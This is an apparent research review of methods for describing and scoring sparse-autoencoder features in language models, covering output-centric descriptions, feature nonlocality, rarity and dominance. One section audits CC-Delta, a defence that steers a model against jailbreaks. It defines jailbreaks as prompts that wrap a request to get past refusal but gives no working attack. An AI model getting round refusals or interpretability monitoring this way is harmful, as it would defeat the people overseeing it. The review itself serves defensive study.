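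A description of what activates a feature and a description of what it promotes can differ even when both are correct. A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives the example of a feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. It fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "day" and "year". It probably helps complete phrases such as "election year", which neither description would reveal alone.

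Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones, and the description passes if the fitting sentences activate the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of text, one written with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and has to pick the set that matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed for two of the sets of SAE features. The combined method shows the explainer the evidence from all three methods.

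| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP: input | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP: output | GPT-2 small, residual stream: input | GPT-2 small, residual stream: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |

MaxAct is much better at the input test. The paper generally finds that the other two methods are better at the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj passed the output test 56.5% of the time and MaxAct 49.2%. In the table, however, the three methods differ by little more than the margins of error, which are two to three points. The more consistent result is that combining the evidence helps, especially on the input test.

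VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers and improved with depth. Its formula would lead us to expect this, because it ignores what the remaining layers do to the feature's direction, and fewer layers remain near the end. TokenChange avoids this shortcut by running the remaining layers. Both methods are limited to effects that show up in particular tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention that both methods may struggle with features that track position in the text.

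The input test can also reverse a comparison, because it favors neurons over SAE features. A neuron has some non-zero value on nearly any text, so even a useless description has roughly an even chance of passing. With a useless description, a typical SAE feature would be inactive on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, 85.6% of MaxAct descriptions passed for neurons, compared with 56.4% for the SAE features in the table, but this difference does not mean that neurons are easier to describe.

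Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features in Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the VocabProj description was more general. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. How abstract a feature seems can therefore depend on whether the description covers its inputs or its effects.

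Output-centred methods can also describe features that never fire in a sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features and used their descriptions and promoted tokens to build prompts for them. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most successes came from prompts with only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so many of these features may still not fire on ordinary text.

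### What a layer number can stand in for

A feature's layer is a reasonable indicator of how directly the feature acts on the output, so it can help decide which tests to run. For a feature in the last third of a model, a low detection score should prompt an intervention test before anyone concludes that the feature has no clear meaning. A poor VocabProj description is weak evidence that an early-layer feature has no clear meaning, because the method is unreliable in early layers.

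Researchers should compare layers across models by relative depth, because layer 19 is about three quarters of the way through Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but less than halfway through Gemma 2 9B. They should also analyze residual-stream and MLP features separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the best output scores were about 66% for residual-stream features and only 45 to 50% for MLP features, possibly because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

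Layer number is a poor substitute for abstractness, firing rate or number of meanings, even if these change with depth. Two layers can have the same average accuracy for different reasons. Suppose that 80% of the features in layer 10 are tied to particular words and have an accuracy of 0.80, while the other 20% depend on context and have an accuracy of 0.60. The average is 0.76. Suppose that layer 32 has equal numbers of each kind, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.64. The average is again 0.76, but this overestimates the accuracy for context-dependent features in layer 32 by 12 percentage points.

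A fall in average accuracy would be just as ambiguous, since it could come entirely from a growing share of context-dependent features. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each feature depends on context. One such measure is feature nonlocality, which tracks the spread of the input positions that influence a feature's activation.

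## Measuring abstractness and its effect on accuracy

The quickest way to rate a feature's abstractness is to have a person or a language model read its label. "The name Robert" would get a low rating and "expressions of uncertainty" a high one. But this only works if the label is right. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". A rater would call the feature concrete, because the label leaves out the context that makes it fire. A label can also be too abstract. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* includes a feature that fires on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but has a label about people or entities that have authority over something.

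Rating abstractness from the label is also circular, because the labeling errors being measured affect which group each feature goes in. Suppose that 100 features depend on context and 100 on particular words. The labels are right for 60 of the context-dependent features and 90 of the word-based ones, and every wrong label names a particular word. A rater who sees only the labels would put 60 features in the abstract group, all correctly labeled, and 140 in the concrete group, 90 of them correctly labeled. Accuracy would appear to be 100% for abstract features and 64% for concrete ones, when the true figures are 60% and 90%.

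### Ratings based on activations

Researchers can instead rate a feature's abstractness by its behaviour, and they have measured different behaviours. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, look at how steadily a feature stays active. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should be active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words like "plants". They reserve 20% of their SAE's features for high-level content and train these features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. They argue that ordinary SAEs recover mostly token-specific features because these SAEs treat each token separately. If so, a random sample of features from an ordinary SAE may contain few abstract ones to test.

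A simpler measure is the variety of tokens on which a feature fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics* sums the activation on each distinct token across a feature's strongest examples and takes the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one distinct token and high for one that fires on many.

Entropy measures the variety of tokens a feature fires on, and the paper describes it as only an indirect measure of abstractness. It can differ from how much a feature depends on context. For example, a feature that fires on any of 500 surnames has high entropy but may need no context, while entropy is zero for a feature that fires only on full stops in legal documents, even though that feature depends on the rest of the passage.

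### Calculating feature nonlocality

Feature nonlocality measures dependence on context more directly. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculate it as follows:

1. Run the model over a corpus and find the places where the feature fires most strongly, usually 32 of them. For each, keep a passage of 128 tokens that ends with the firing token.
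2. For each position *t* in the passage, compute the gradient of the feature's final activation *z* with respect to **x**ₜ, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. The squared length of the gradient is that position's influence:

$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right\rVert^2$$

3. Divide by the total, so that the influences add up to 1:

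$$p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{s} J_{s}}$$

4. Take the entropy in bits, then average it over the passages:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

*H* is 0 if a single position has all the influence, and 7 bits if all 128 positions have equal influence. In general, influence spread evenly over 2ᴴ positions has an entropy of *H* bits.

Take an invented feature for the name "Robert". The squared gradient is 13 at "Robert", 1 at each of three nearby tokens and 0 everywhere else, so the shares are 13/16 and three times 1/16:

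$$H = \tfrac{13}{16}\log_2\tfrac{16}{13} + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 4 \approx 0.24 + 0.75 = 0.99 \text{ bits}$$

Now take a topic feature. Eight words about the topic share half of the influence, and 32 other tokens share the other half. Each topic word has a share of 1/16 and each other token 1/64:

$$H = 8\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 4 + 32\cdot\tfrac{1}{64}\cdot 6 = 2 + 3 = 5 \text{ bits}$$

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Lin and colleagues measured 0.98 bits for a feature that fires on the name Robert and about 5 bits for one that fires on expressions of uncertainty.

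Their results also show that a feature's label reveals little about its abstractness. Two features in that layer have the same label, "references to specific individuals or names", but their nonlocality is 4.76 and 3.62 bits. Features with labels about conditional language or uncertainty range from about 1.4 to 5.1 bits. To explain how this can happen, Lin and colleagues describe two features that might both get a label about beauty, one that fires on the word itself and another that fires when a passage describes something beautiful.

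Nonlocality also has limitations as a measure of abstractness. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a token's numerical representation, which may differ from the effect of replacing the word. The calculation uses the strongest activations, and weaker ones may depend on context differently. A feature can also draw on many positions for reasons unrelated to meaning. One that counts the items in a list would do so without being abstract in any interesting sense.

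### Stability across texts and layers

If nonlocality is a property of the feature, features should rank in much the same order on any text. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B by nonlocality on Wikipedia articles, school maths problems and Python code. In layer 5, the rank correlations between pairs of corpora were 0.85 to 0.92. They fell with depth, to between 0.71 and 0.73 in layer 20.

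The ranking was less stable in Llama-3-8B, where the average correlation was 0.61 in layer 6 and 0.40 in layer 15. Part of this instability is measurement noise. Lin and colleagues compared two halves of the examples from the same corpus and estimated that even a perfectly stable ranking would have reached a correlation of only 0.76 in layer 15. The gap between 0.40 and 0.76 is still large, so anyone working with this model should measure nonlocality on the same corpus as the explanation scores.

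Average nonlocality in Gemma 2 2B rises through the first half of the model and levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 26. The Llama and Qwen models follow the same pattern. Lin and colleagues also calculated the nonlocality of the whole residual stream, which follows a broadly similar curve. A feature's nonlocality therefore seems to depend partly on its layer, and a value of 4 bits may be high in layer 3 but ordinary in layer 20. Comparing features within one layer avoids this problem. The second half of the model is also a good place to study abstractness, because average nonlocality changes little with depth there.

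### Reasoning features that track words

Another approach is to vary words and meaning separately. An abstract feature should stay inactive when its usual words appear without their usual meaning, and it should keep firing when the words change but the meaning stays the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to features that seem to represent reasoning.

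They began with a collection of written-out reasoning and a collection of ordinary web text. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each 64-token passage and compared the average of these values between the two collections. They kept the 100 features with the largest difference, measured as Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. Researchers often call features chosen this way reasoning features.

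Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into the web text and again calculated

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}} - \bar a_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

A feature counted as "token-driven" if its *d* was statistically significant and at least 0.8. Two weaker grades covered significant values down to 0.2, and all other features counted as context-dependent. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly to the inserted words.

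Ma and colleagues then ran a second test on 248 context-dependent features. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, guessed what each feature detects and wrote counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that might activate the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that might not. The researchers judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

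The first result is more convincing than the second, but Ma and colleagues classified each feature by whichever way of inserting words had the strongest effect, which makes word dependence easier to find. The search for counterexamples was even stricter, since it could run for ten rounds and could stop after finding three texts of each kind. The sensitivity results of Tian and colleagues show that even good features miss some similar texts, so few features of any sort might survive this search. The zero out of 248 suggests that no candidate tracks reasoning reliably, but some could still respond partly to it. The 64-token passages may also have been too short to contain much reasoning.

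Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. They model the activation on reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where **v**₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as the word "wait", and **g** is random variation over *m* other directions, standing for the many ways to express the same reasoning. A sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero. The expected squared length of what remains of the varied part is at most

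$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With invented values of *a* = *b* = 1, λ = 0.5 and *m* = 100, the cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.75. A typical coordinate of the varied part is about 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25, and at most 1.4% of that part's expected squared length remains. Ma and colleagues call the model intentionally simplified, and it leaves out how an SAE learns its directions. It still shows how an SAE could capture the word "wait" and lose most of the reasoning that comes with it, even when the language model represents both.

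### Comparing nonlocality with these tests

Lin and colleagues repeated the word-insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of a larger DeepSeek model. They used four layers and two sets of SAEs. Features with higher nonlocality responded less to inserted words, with rank correlations from −0.39 to −0.46. A randomly chosen context-dependent feature had higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73 to 84% of the time, against 50% by chance.

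Nonlocality can sort features into rough groups, but it does not give a fixed cut-off. In layer 12, where the separation was best, average nonlocality was 4.71 bits for context-dependent features and 4.19 bits for token-driven ones. Even the token-driven average was far above the 0.98 bits of the "Robert" feature in Gemma.

For the paraphrase test, Lin and colleagues measured how much of the original activation remains after a change to the text:

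$$R = \frac{z_{\text{changed}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *z*_base is the activation on an unrelated text. A feature's robustness is its median *R* for paraphrases minus its median *R* for versions with the same tokens in a random order. A feature that keeps 70% of its activation under paraphrase and 40% under shuffling would score 0.3. Robustness correlated weakly with nonlocality across 96 features (0.27, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.45), so features with higher nonlocality tended to have fewer false negatives of this kind. These tests cover only features associated with reasoning in one model, and nonlocality might separate other kinds of features better or worse.

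### The jailbreak audit

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. CC-Delta, a method for defending against jailbreaks, selects SAE features whose activation on a harmful request changes a lot when the request is wrapped in a jailbreak. It then steers the model with those features. Lin and colleagues reproduced the method on the DeepSeek model and calculated the nonlocality of the 25 features it selected.

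Of these 25 features, 21 had a nonlocality of exactly zero and fired almost exclusively on the first token of the unwrapped request. A feature at the first position has no earlier context, so all the influence on it comes from that token. These features seem to detect the start of the text, which the wrapper moves elsewhere. The other four responded to the content.

Lin and colleagues then steered the model with each group separately and tested it on 404 harmful requests wrapped in a kind of jailbreak that had played no part in selecting the features:

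| Steering | Successful defences |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| All 25 features | 88.7% |
| The 21 positional features | 91.1% |
| The 4 content features | 50.4% |
| Random direction, at the strength used for the 21 | 63.0% |
| Random direction, at the strength used for all 25 | 77.5% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the positional features. Someone who knew only how CC-Delta chose these features, and that steering with them worked, could easily have labelled them "recognises harmful requests", which fits both facts but is wrong. Random directions also helped, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing the model and not from anything specific to the features. The audit could have identified the positional features without nonlocality, by listing the positions where each feature fires, but nonlocality can flag them without anyone having to suspect the problem beforehand.

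### Explanation scores and abstractness

These results show that features with abstract-sounding labels often respond to something simpler, but not whether features that actually are abstract get worse explanations. Nonlocality alone cannot settle this, because it measures where a feature's information comes from rather than whether its description is right, and Lin and colleagues did not score explanations. Few direct measurements exist, and none of the comparisons below clearly holds both depth and firing rate fixed.

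The closest is by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE gives each feature *j* a memory of its earlier activations:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here *a* is the feature's activation on the current token and *h* is its running state. The SAE learns λ for each feature, and a value near 1 means the feature's state lasts for many tokens. The 1% of features with the highest λ, called slow features, tend to follow broad subjects. The half with the lowest λ, called fast features, tend to respond to words, letters or grammar.

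Luo and colleagues used the simulation approach from OpenAI's study and got an average score of 0.84 for slow features and 0.93 for fast ones in Pythia-160M, a small research model. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.89. Each comparison is within one layer, so depth cannot explain the gap, although the groups could still differ in firing rate.

The test may also be unfair to slow features. Luo and colleagues scored activations token by token, and slow features fire disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions. "Text about biology" could correctly describe such a feature without letting the simulator predict which commas activate it. Luo and colleagues mention this mismatch. They also found that a simple classifier could identify the subject of a text from the slow features' states almost as well as from features chosen with subject labels, so the slow features clearly carry information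 about subjects, even where individual descriptions score lower. A detection test on long passages would help determine how much of the gap of about 0.1 comes from the descriptions.

Luo and colleagues also scored the SAE design of Bhalla and colleagues, and found that the scores of its high-level and low-level features differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. This is only weak evidence against an effect of abstractness, because the two groups did not differ clearly in how long their signals persisted.

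*Automated Interpretability Metrics* plots fuzzing scores against token entropy for individual features in Pythia-6.9B. In versions of the model with random weights, features that fire on a wider variety of tokens (higher entropy) have worse scores. The relationship is weaker in the trained model, where some features have both high entropy and high scores. By this rough measure, features that are not tied to one word can still get good descriptions. The paper gives only scatter plots, without correlation coefficients, and the plots do not separate the effect of entropy from that of firing rate.

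Comparisons between layers are harder to interpret because layers differ in depth as well as abstractness. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that revises its descriptions of features over several rounds. Its descriptions of what activates a feature were most reliable in layer 0, where features often capture word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. In layer 18, many features are semantic. With revision, the rating there for how clearly a description connects a feature's activations to its effects rose from 2.62 to 3.94, equal to the final rating in layer 0. Some abstract features may therefore score badly at first only because their descriptions need more revision.

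The choice of test could bias the comparison in either direction. According to Puri and colleagues, simulation tends to favour broad, high-level explanations, while tests that use small sets of generated texts work less well for abstract concepts. A study that used only one kind of test could mistake that test's bias for an effect of abstractness.

Firing rate could also hide an effect. A topic feature may be active on many tokens in a document, while a feature for an uncommon surname is active on very few. If features with higher firing rates are easier to explain, this would partly cancel out any harm from abstractness. The partial correlation between nonlocality *H* and score *S*, with firing rate *F* held fixed, is

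$$r_{HS\cdot F} = \frac{r_{HS} - r_{HF}\,r_{SF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HF}^2)(1-r_{SF}^2)}}$$

With hypothetical correlations of −0.10 between nonlocality and score, 0.40 between nonlocality and firing rate, and 0.40 between score and firing rate, the partial correlation between nonlocality and score is −0.26/0.84, or about −0.31. The effect would be negligible in the raw data but moderate among features with similar firing rates. If rarer features were easier to explain, controlling for firing rate would shrink the effect.

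## Measuring the effect of how often a feature fires

Rarity can cause three separate problems for feature explanations. The explainer may have too few activating texts to identify the pattern. The scorer may have too few to test whether the description is right. The SAE may also have no feature for a rare concept. Running the model over more text eases the first two problems, but it cannot add a feature that the SAE never learned.

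### How many activating texts a corpus contains

A feature with firing rate *p* should fire about λ = *Np* times in a corpus of *N* tokens. If each firing is independent of the others, the probability that the feature never fires is

$$P(0) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-\lambda}$$

For a corpus of 10 million tokens, the size that Paulo and colleagues used, this gives:

| Firing rate | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Chance of no firings | Tokens needed for 200 expected firings |
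|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | practically 0 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | practically 0 | 20 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | 200 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% | 2 billion |

In practice the shortage is often worse, because firings come in clusters. A document about an obscure chemical mentions it several times, while most documents never mention it. If each relevant document makes the feature fire five times, one expected firing corresponds to 0.2 expected relevant documents, and the chance of no firings rises from 37% to 82%. An explainer also learns less from five firings in one document than from five in different documents.

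The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues requires 140 separate passages for each feature, 40 for the description and 100 for the test. A feature has a 95% chance of supplying them if it is expected to fire about 160 times, or once every 62,500 tokens. A feature that fires once every 100,000 tokens would usually supply enough passages for the description but not for the full test.

It's less clear how much a shortage of examples harms the description itself. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer more examples raised scores only slightly, which suggests that a feature with somewhat fewer than 40 examples can still get a decent description. This finding provides little evidence about features with only three examples.

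### Firing counts in Gemma 2 9B

The full counts from Paulo and colleagues show that the share of rarely firing features in Gemma 2 9B depends on the text, the passage length and the dictionary size. The figures are averages over layers, and the Pile is the text closer to the SAEs' training data.

| Dictionary | Text | Passage length | Never fired | Fired about 200 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
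| 131,000 features | Web text | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 features | Web text | 1,024 tokens | 5% | not reported |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 features | Web text | 256 tokens | not reported | about 10% |

On the Pile, 14% of features fired at least once but fewer than 200 times, compared with 15% on web text. Better-matched text therefore gets most features to fire, but not necessarily often enough to test.

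Longer passages also cut the share of silent features by two thirds. A likely reason is that some features need more than 256 tokens of context before they can fire. Such a feature would look rare in short passages because it is abstract. Anyone who measures firing rates on short passages could then mistake an effect of abstractness for an effect of rarity.

The larger dictionary has three times the share of rarely firing features. Paulo and colleagues suggest that it learned more features specific to its training data. It also has eight times as many features, so if the number active per token stays the same, each fires an eighth as often on average. In layer 32, the larger dictionary has about 51 active features per token. If activations were spread evenly, each feature would fire about 3,900 times in 10 million tokens. But 30% of features fire no more than 200 times, so the distribution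 is very uneven.

Smaller samples make more features look dead, so a count of dead features means little without the number of tokens sampled. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* includes an analysis on about 12,000 tokens. In a sample of that size, a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens has an expected count of 0.12 and an 89% chance of looking dead.

Features that fire too rarely to test also make the overall accuracy of descriptions uncertain. Suppose 75% of descriptions are right among the 70% of features that fire often enough. If every description of an untested feature is wrong, the overall figure is 52.5%, and if every one is right, it is 82.5%. With only 15% untested, as on the Pile, the range narrows to between 64% and 79%. Researchers who quote only the 75% assume that descriptions of rare features are right just as often as the others.

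### Testing a description on few examples

If a feature's true recall is 0.8, measuring it on 100 activating passages gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With five passages, the margin is about 35 points, which makes the result almost useless for judging that feature.

For the average over a group of rare features, the shortage matters much less. Suppose recall averages 0.8 across features with a standard deviation of 0.2, and researchers test *m* features on *k* passages each. The variance of the group's average is then

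$$\frac{1}{m}\left(0.2^2 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2^2}{k}\right) = \frac{1}{m}\left(0.04 + \frac{0.12}{k}\right)$$

With 400 features, the margin of error is 2.0 points for *k* = 100 and 2.5 points for *k* = 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between features, so testing each feature lightly gives nearly as precise an average as testing it thoroughly. A study can therefore estimate the average accuracy of descriptions of rare features, even if it can't determine which descriptions to trust.

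Random test texts can also miss a rare feature entirely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A hundred random passages of 32 tokens have a 73% chance of containing neither. A scorer given the description "mentions of Socrates" would then answer "inactive" every time and get a perfect score, even though the description omits Los Angeles. Selecting passages that activate the feature solves this, but precision on the resulting sample no longer measures precision on ordinary text.

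To see why, let π be the share of passages that activate the feature in ordinary text. Let *s* be the description's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and let *c* be its specificity, the share of inactive passages that the scorer rejects. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

If a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, a description with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of about 0.09%. In a million passages, 100 are active. The scorer accepts 90 of these and 99,990 inactive ones, so only 90 of the 100,080 accepted passages are active. On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the same description would have a precision of 90%.

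For a feature that is active in one passage in 20, the same sensitivity and specificity give a precision of 32%. Precision in ordinary text therefore falls as features become rarer, so a study that used it to compare rare and common features would find a difference even if their descriptions were equally good. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem.

The low precision still matters to anyone using the description to find relevant passages. For half of the passages it accepts to be correct, the scorer can accept at most 0.009% of inactive ones. The usual 100 inactive passages are far too few to check this. If the scorer gets all 100 right, its true error rate could still be 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.009%, it would have to judge about 33,000 random inactive passages without a mistake. Testing on inactive passages chosen to resemble the active ones takes far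 fewer trials, but it doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary text.

### Concepts that never get a feature

All of this assumes that the concept has a feature. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues examined dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that rarer concepts systematically needed larger dictionaries to have a feature. A concept became more likely than not to have its own feature when its frequency reached very roughly one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that fire at all. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was roughly one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features.

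This result comes from one long-superseded model, and SAE training has since improved. For example, OpenAI reported that only 7% of the features were dead in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. But the relationship has a general cause, which is that a feature useful once in a billion tokens reduces the total reconstruction error very little.

An SAE without a feature for a rare poison might represent it with a feature for chemistry, one for danger and one for the first letters of its name. The descriptions of all three could be accurate, but someone reading them would still not learn that the text was about that poison. Accuracy scores for existing features don't include this kind of error. Measuring such omissions requires starting from a list of concepts with known frequencies and checking what share of them have a feature.

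Larger dictionaries cover more concepts, but the features they add tend to fire rarely, as the Gemma counts suggest. Tian and colleagues also found that features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. Yet Paulo and colleagues report that descriptions of features from larger SAEs get higher scores. If rarity made descriptions much less accurate, we might expect lower scores. The comparison isn't decisive, because larger dictionaries may split broad concepts into narrower ones that are easier to describe, and the rarest features fire on too few passages to be tested.

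Another option is a specialised SAE for rare concepts, which Muhamed, Diab and Smith propose in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). Suppose a concept appears once in 50 million tokens of web text but once in 5,000 tokens of text from its own field. By the rule above, an SAE trained only on that field might learn a feature for it with a dictionary of several thousand live features instead of 50 million. But whoever chooses the training text has to know roughly what to look for, which is easier for a branch of chemistry than for a goal that a model conceals.

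### The dominance study

If rare features were the hard ones, features that fire often and strongly should be easy. Zhang and Wang report the opposite in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, although what they measure is dominance and not firing rate. A feature's dominance on a token is its share of all feature activation there, and its mean dominance is the average of this share over all tokens:

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right] = P(f_i \neq 0)\;\times\;\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_i(x) \mid f_i \neq 0\big]$$

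A feature's mean dominance is its firing rate multiplied by its average share of the activation when it is active. Mean dominance usually rises with firing rate, but two features with the same mean dominance can fire at very different rates. For example, a feature that fires on one token in 10 and supplies 1% of the activation on those tokens has a mean dominance of 0.1%, as does a feature that fires on one token in 100 and supplies 10%.

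Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, mostly on small models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. For each SAE, they collected activations on roughly 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens and kept the features that fired in at least 80 of these sequences. They ranked these features by mean dominance, divided them into quarters and sampled 20 from each. They then asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to describe each feature in at most 15 words, based on the 20 sequences that activated it most strongly.

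To test a description, the same model read it along with three new examples, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranked the examples by activation. The score is the share of questions in which it ranked all three correctly, which guessing would achieve one time in six.

Features in the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small but consistent enough to be statistically clear, and it went in this direction in 65% of SAEs. It also varied with SAE design. The seven designs differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero:

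| SAE design | Median active features per token | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 49 | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.9 |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 61.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| TopK | 100 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| PAnneal | 292 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| Standard ReLU | 354 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| JumpReLU | 682 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
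| Gated | 1,383 | 60.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 |

The gap is largest where few features are active at once, and it disappears or reverses in the two designs with the most active features. Zhang and Wang argue that when hundreds of features share the activation, none of them dominates enough for the measure to be very informative. They support this with tests on artificial data whose sparsity they could control, where all 15 JumpReLU SAEs had a significant gap.

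They also counted two features as redundant when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's activations after openings such as "His ultimate" usually made "aim" more likely as the next word, by similar amounts.

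This kind of redundancy makes firing rates harder to interpret. If an SAE splits one direction among ten features that fire in different contexts, each fires about a tenth as often as the model uses the direction. A feature may therefore fire rarely because of how the SAE split the direction, even if the underlying concept is common. The descriptions could also be right about when each feature fires without showing that all ten do much the same thing.

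### How far the dominance result reaches

Dominant features usually fire more often, so a high firing rate could have caused the gap. To check, Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one that ranked close to it in firing rate. In this analysis, dominant features scored 1.6 points lower before matching, about 2 points lower with looser matching, and 2.5 points lower with the closest matching (95% interval 1.2 to 3.7).

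If frequent firing by itself made features harder to describe, matching features by firing rate should have narrowed the gap. The gap grew slightly instead, so the study provides no evidence of this effect. However, the closest matching left out 45% of the dominant features, probably including many of the most frequent ones, which have few potential matches with similar rates.

The 15-word instruction does not seem to cause the gap either. On 28 SAEs, the gap was 4.5 points with that instruction, 4.1 with a 30-word limit and 4.8 with a 60-word limit. Its size depends on which models write and judge the descriptions. When Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, filled these two roles in all four combinations on six SAEs, dominant features always did worse on average, by 3 to 19 points.

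The scoring method is a more serious limit. For two SAEs with large gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, Zhang and Wang also ran a test of only whether marked tokens activate the feature. On that test the gaps disappeared, and dominant features scored a fraction of a point higher. They take this as evidence that ordinary tests miss a real failure. The result also means that descriptions of dominant features may be just as good for predicting when a feature fires and worse only for predicting how strongly, which matters less to a reader who wants to know whether a feature is about deception.

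The result also varies between models. Dominant features scored 2.7 points higher than the rest in the GPT-2 SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained, but 6.3 points lower in one set of Pythia SAEs. Among larger models, dominant features scored lower than the rest in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42 to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. If there were no effect, we would expect them to score lower in about half of the SAEs.

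The 128 concepts underlying the artificial data were known, so features could be checked without a language model as judge. In 71 of 105 SAEs, dominant features had a significantly smaller gap between their best-matching and second-best concepts than other features did, which suggests that more of them mix meanings. But on average they also correlated more strongly with their best-matching concept, at 0.45 against 0.27 for other features. It is therefore too sweeping to describe dominant features simply as "less interpretable", even on this data.

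A large share of activation also doesn't guarantee a large influence on the model's behaviour. A feature that is always on at the same level can take up a large share on every token while providing later layers with no information that distinguishes one text from another. An overseer prioritising influential features would need to combine dominance with an intervention test.

### Features that fire almost everywhere

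In several SAE designs, the most frequent feature typically fires on 99% of tokens or more. Usually only 0.02 to 0.04% of a dictionary's features fire on more than 90% of tokens, or about 13 to 26 features in a dictionary of 65,536. In the most extreme SAE that Zhang and Wang found, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10% of features fired that often.

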